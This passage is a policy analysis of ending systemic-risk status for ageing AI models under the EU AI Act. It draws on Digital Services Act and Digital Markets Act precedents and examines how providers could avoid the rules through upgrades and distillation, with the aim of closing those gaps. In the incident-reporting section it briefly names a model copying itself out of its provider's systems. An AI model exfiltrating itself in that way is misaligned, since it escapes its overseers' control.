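The three-year figures are extrapolations, and small errors in the doubling time change them greatly. But even at the slower pace, a review every three years would be far too infrequent for a test based on rank. With a ten-point margin, a model that launched at the frontier would fall outside the margin after about eight months. An annual review would catch this four months later, and a three-year review 28 months later.

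A six-month review would come slightly too early. The provider of a designated model must wait six months before its first request and another six after a refusal, so applying too early can lead to a longer wait. If it applies at month six and the Commission refuses at month nine, it cannot apply again until month 15. If it waits until month eight, when the model has crossed the margin, and the Commission again takes three months, it has its answer by month 11.

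The one-year clock should start when the provider places the model on the market. A provider often has to notify the Commission before the main training run, so a clock that started at notification could run out only a few months after launch.

These calculations describe the newest models. Suppose an old model can carry out hacking tasks that take an expert two hours. Three years later, if the pace held, the best models would manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year. The old model could still do its two-hour tasks, and a company with poor security would be no safer from them. The 512-fold increase is strong evidence that newer models have overtaken the old one, but it is not evidence that the old one has become harmless.

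The old model's danger can still change, for example with new software or a different number of users, but not necessarily as fast as the frontier advances. Checking a model's rank against public indices takes little enough work to do every few months. Retesting dangerous abilities takes more work, so it makes most sense after an event that could have changed the result, and also at a longer fixed interval, perhaps every two years, in case nobody noticed such an event.

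### How the Digital Services Act ends a designation

The Digital Services Act has an upper tier much like systemic-risk status. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each service individually. It must end the designation if the service stays below that number for an uninterrupted year, according to the provision reprinted in the compliance company Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The European Commission says that services must update their user figures at least every six months and that a newly designated service has four months to comply.

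The waiting period stops services from repeatedly entering and leaving the upper tier. A platform with 46 million users in the first half of every year and 44 million in the second would stay in that tier all year. Without the waiting period, it would join each January and leave each July. It would have to build up its auditing and risk teams for a few months at a time, and the Commission would have to issue two decisions a year about a platform that had hardly changed.

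The delay applies only to removing a designation, which makes sense because a service can grow quickly. The online marketplace Temu began operating in the EU in April 2023. By October 2024 it reported about 93.7 million monthly users, more than twice the threshold, according to the European Commission's *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). A one-year wait before designation would have left Temu without the extra duties for much of its fastest growth.

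By November 2025 the Commission had designated 25 services and released one, the pornographic platform Stripchat. *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* (European Commission, 2025) reports that Stripchat asked for release and the Commission confirmed that its user numbers had been below the threshold for a full year. The extra duties then continued for another four months. One case is little evidence of how well the rule works, but it shows that even an exit that looks automatic began with a request and an assessment.

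### How the Digital Markets Act reviews a designation

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 4, the Commission can reconsider a designation at any time, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have changed substantially or the decision rested on wrong information. It must also review every gatekeeper at least once every three years. The duties continue during a review, so a company gains nothing by prolonging it.

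The Commission planned its first three-year reviews for 2026, covering Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which it had designated in September 2023. In April 2025, about 19 months after designating Facebook Marketplace, Meta's platform for buying and selling goods, the Commission removed it outside the scheduled review. Meta had changed the service and asked for its removal.

Meta was also challenging the original designation in court. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Marketplace Wins EU Court Reprieve From Big Tech Law* (2026) reports that the General Court ruled in Meta's favour on Marketplace in June 2026 because the Commission had not taken account of significant changes Meta made before the decision. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026) reports that the ruling had little practical effect, since Marketplace had left the list more than a year earlier.

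The case took 33 months from designation to judgment. If the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 300-fold in that time. A provider that went to court over its model's rank would therefore get a judgment on an outdated ranking, so a quick administrative review would help it far more than a right of appeal. The ruling also suggests that the Commission should use up-to-date evidence when it designates an ageing model, including changes the provider made shortly before designation.

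The law's test for entry is slower still, because it presumes a company has a lasting position only if its service has met the user thresholds in each of the last three financial years. During the 2026 review, some respondents told the Commission that this was too slow for AI platforms, but the Commission kept the rule. A three-year entry test would be useless for AI models, because a leading model typically holds first place for about seven weeks.

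### Whether models need a waiting period

User numbers rise and fall, but the gap between an unchanged model and the frontier almost always grows, and regaining customers does not close it. A model is therefore much less likely to move repeatedly in and out of systemic-risk status if that status depends on rank rather than on user numbers. Under a rank test, such reversals would come mainly from revisions to an index, the withdrawal of a leading model, or upgrades to the old model.

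A long wait would also keep the status on models that had fallen far behind. If the Commission required a model to stay outside a ten-point margin for a full year, the model would be 24 to 26 points behind by the time it lost the status, about 20 months after launch. A three-month wait would add only about four points to the gap and cover one or two revisions of the index, which seems enough for judging rank.

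The Digital Services Act's requirement of a full year below the threshold suits a test of a model's reach better than a test of its capability. Business customers may leave an old model when a new one comes out, then return a few months later because the new one breaks their software. Waiting achieves nothing for a capability threshold, because an unchanged model with unchanged tools will have the same abilities in a year.

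### What should survive release

Stripchat lost its designation on the day the Commission opened formal proceedings against it for suspected failures to protect children. Losing the designation did not clear it of breaches it might already have committed. *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* (Lacourt, 2025) notes that Stripchat's general duties continued, including the protection of minors, and that Cyprus's broadcasting regulator took over supervision.

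Losing systemic-risk status under the AI Act would be simpler in one respect, since the AI Office supervises general-purpose models with or without it. It would also be more abrupt, because under the Commission's guidelines the extra duties end as soon as the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. A four-month transition like Stripchat's would give businesses that use the model time to arrange their own checks.

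The ordinary duties continue by law, but they would be more useful if the provider also recorded in the model's documentation when its systemic-risk status ended and what the last evaluation found. If the provider of an open-weight model would no longer have to keep such documentation, the Commission could ask for a public summary before it agrees to end the status.

Incident reporting is the most valuable of the extra duties to keep, and it requires little work if nothing goes wrong. Without it, the Commission may never learn of an event that should make it reconsider the model's status. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying itself out of the provider's systems. Attackers who steal a closed model can run it without its filters, so a theft could undo the reasons for removing its systemic-risk status.

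Even after it stops selling the model, the provider should either delete its copies of the stored parameters or keep protecting them until an open-weight model is just as good in every dangerous field, since a thief could then download that model instead. The provider should also maintain the filters on a closed model, which costs little if it already updates them for a newer one.

None of these extra duties would bind a provider once its model loses the status. Providers of models without the status may still sign the Code of Practice commitments meant for models that have it, and the Commission could invite an applicant to do so. When setting a fine, the Commission may also count in a provider's favour any commitments it has carried out. But a provider could later withdraw from a voluntary commitment with limited consequences.

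The existing rules for returning a model to the class also have gaps. The duty to notify again covers only the facts behind an accepted rebuttal, which cannot include safeguards, so a provider that later removed its filters could argue that none of the relevant facts had changed. A provider released from the class after reassessment has no express duty to notify again. The Commission can request information from any provider of a general-purpose model, but it would have to know what to ask for in order to discover the change and issue a new designation.

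A better decision to remove the status would record the model's test scores, tools and number of EU users on that day. The provider would agree to report an increase in any of them beyond a stated amount, and the model could then regain the status without a waiting period.

Release could also have the odd effect of imposing duties on some firms that modify the model. Such a firm normally becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic-risk status and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. Release would therefore cut this fallback limit a hundredfold. A firm that used 10^23 FLOP to adapt the model would be far below the limit before release and above it afterwards, and would then owe the ordinary duties for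 its modification.

A product built on a released model may still have special duties under other laws. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, with compliance due by January 2027. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* explains that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service because it can both search the web and answer questions. The designation depends on ChatGPT's users, not on which model it runs. An old model inside ChatGPT would still be part of a service that has to assess its risks, but the same model sold directly to businesses would not.

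### A lighter middle tier

An all-or-nothing rule for the extra duties works poorly for borderline cases such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which probably no longer ranks among the most capable models but may still be dangerous. A middle tier could drop the broader evaluations but still require companies to report incidents, secure the parameters, maintain safeguards and run a short yearly retest in the fields where the model once came near a threshold. This would most help companies whose only systemic-risk model is an old one.

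The Digital Markets Act already has a similar middle tier for companies that do not yet have a lasting position but will foreseeably gain one. The Commission can apply only some of the duties to them, but by April 2026 it had never done so. A middle tier for models could also go unused, or the AI Office might put every difficult case there to avoid a firm decision.

The AI Act has no middle tier, and adding one would need new legislation. The Commission can still lighten the burden in practice, since its guidelines allow providers to combine continuous monitoring with more thorough work at regular intervals, and those intervals could be longer for an overtaken model.

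The Code of Practice can also reduce a company's work through its exemptions for models shown to be at least as safe as a reference model. A company with an old model could use its newer, fully assessed model as the reference. If the old model scores no higher in any dangerous field, has equally strong safeguards and is no easier to get, the work done on the newer model covers most of what the Commission needs to know.

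The safeguards condition will often be the hardest to meet, since a newer model's risks may be acceptable only because of its filters or restricted access. The company would also have to compare the two models in each dangerous field, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

The "boiling frog" objection applies here too, because small errors would add up if one old model's approval rested on another's. The Commission could prevent this by requiring every reference model to have been through the full assessment itself.

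### Avoidance by upgrade or distillation

A provider can reduce a model's reach just before it asks for release. MLex reported that Meta had removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from Facebook Marketplace shortly before it asked the Commission to drop the service from the gatekeeper list. That was a real change. Limiting an old model to fewer businesses would also be a real change, but it becomes avoidance if the provider readmits those customers after release. A duty to report when the number of users returns to its earlier level would deal with that.

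Small upgrades to a model that has lost its systemic-risk status are harder to police. An upgraded model legally remains the same model, so an upgrade does not count as a new launch. Suppose the Commission removes the status from a model that scores 140 on Epoch's index while the leader scores 165. The provider then adds four points every three months. Each step looks small given the uncertainty in the scores. After a year the model is at 156, above GPT-5's score of 150, although the leader has risen to about 180.

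The change would hardly affect a rank test, because the gap would be 24 points instead of 25. A capability threshold might detect the change, but only if someone ran the test again. The Commission should therefore compare each version with the one it released from systemic-risk status, not with the previous version. It should treat new tools the same way.

Outside firms can also upgrade a model in steps. If three firms in turn each add 30% of the original training compute, they add 90% in total, but each stays below the one-third limit. The guidelines do not specify whether the third firm should measure its share against the original model or the one it received.

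Distillation can hide a much larger improvement. A developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's skill with a fraction of the compute. The guidelines require a provider to count the compute it uses to generate private training data, including data it discards, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. If the generated data is public, the provider does not have to count the compute used to produce it either. By contrast, a provider that merges the parameters of two models has to count the training compute of both.

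Suppose a provider distils a new model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train into an older, released model that took 2 × 10^25. Generating the data and training on it might use another 10^24 FLOP. The old model's total would rise by only 5%, well within the 30% error that the guidelines allow in compute estimates. The provider could also distil the new model into a fresh, smaller one that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The compute presumption would not cover that smaller model, so the provider would not have to notify the Commission for crossing the threshold.

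The Commission could not detect this from compute figures, so it would have to ask providers about their methods. It could release a model from the status only if its provider promises to report any distillation from a model that still has it, and could require a short retest in the dangerous fields after each report. Running each of AISI's 70 short tasks five times cost about $3,500, so the cybersecurity part of the retest would cost little.

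Providers make most upgrades to old models for ordinary reasons, not to avoid the rules. They fix errors, repair security flaws and improve filters, and they often use distillation to make a product cheaper to run. If every update reopened the question of a model's status, providers would have a reason to leave released models unrepaired. Only a measured gain in ability or the use of a stronger model's outputs should trigger a review, and a provider that only strengthens its filters should not have to report anything.
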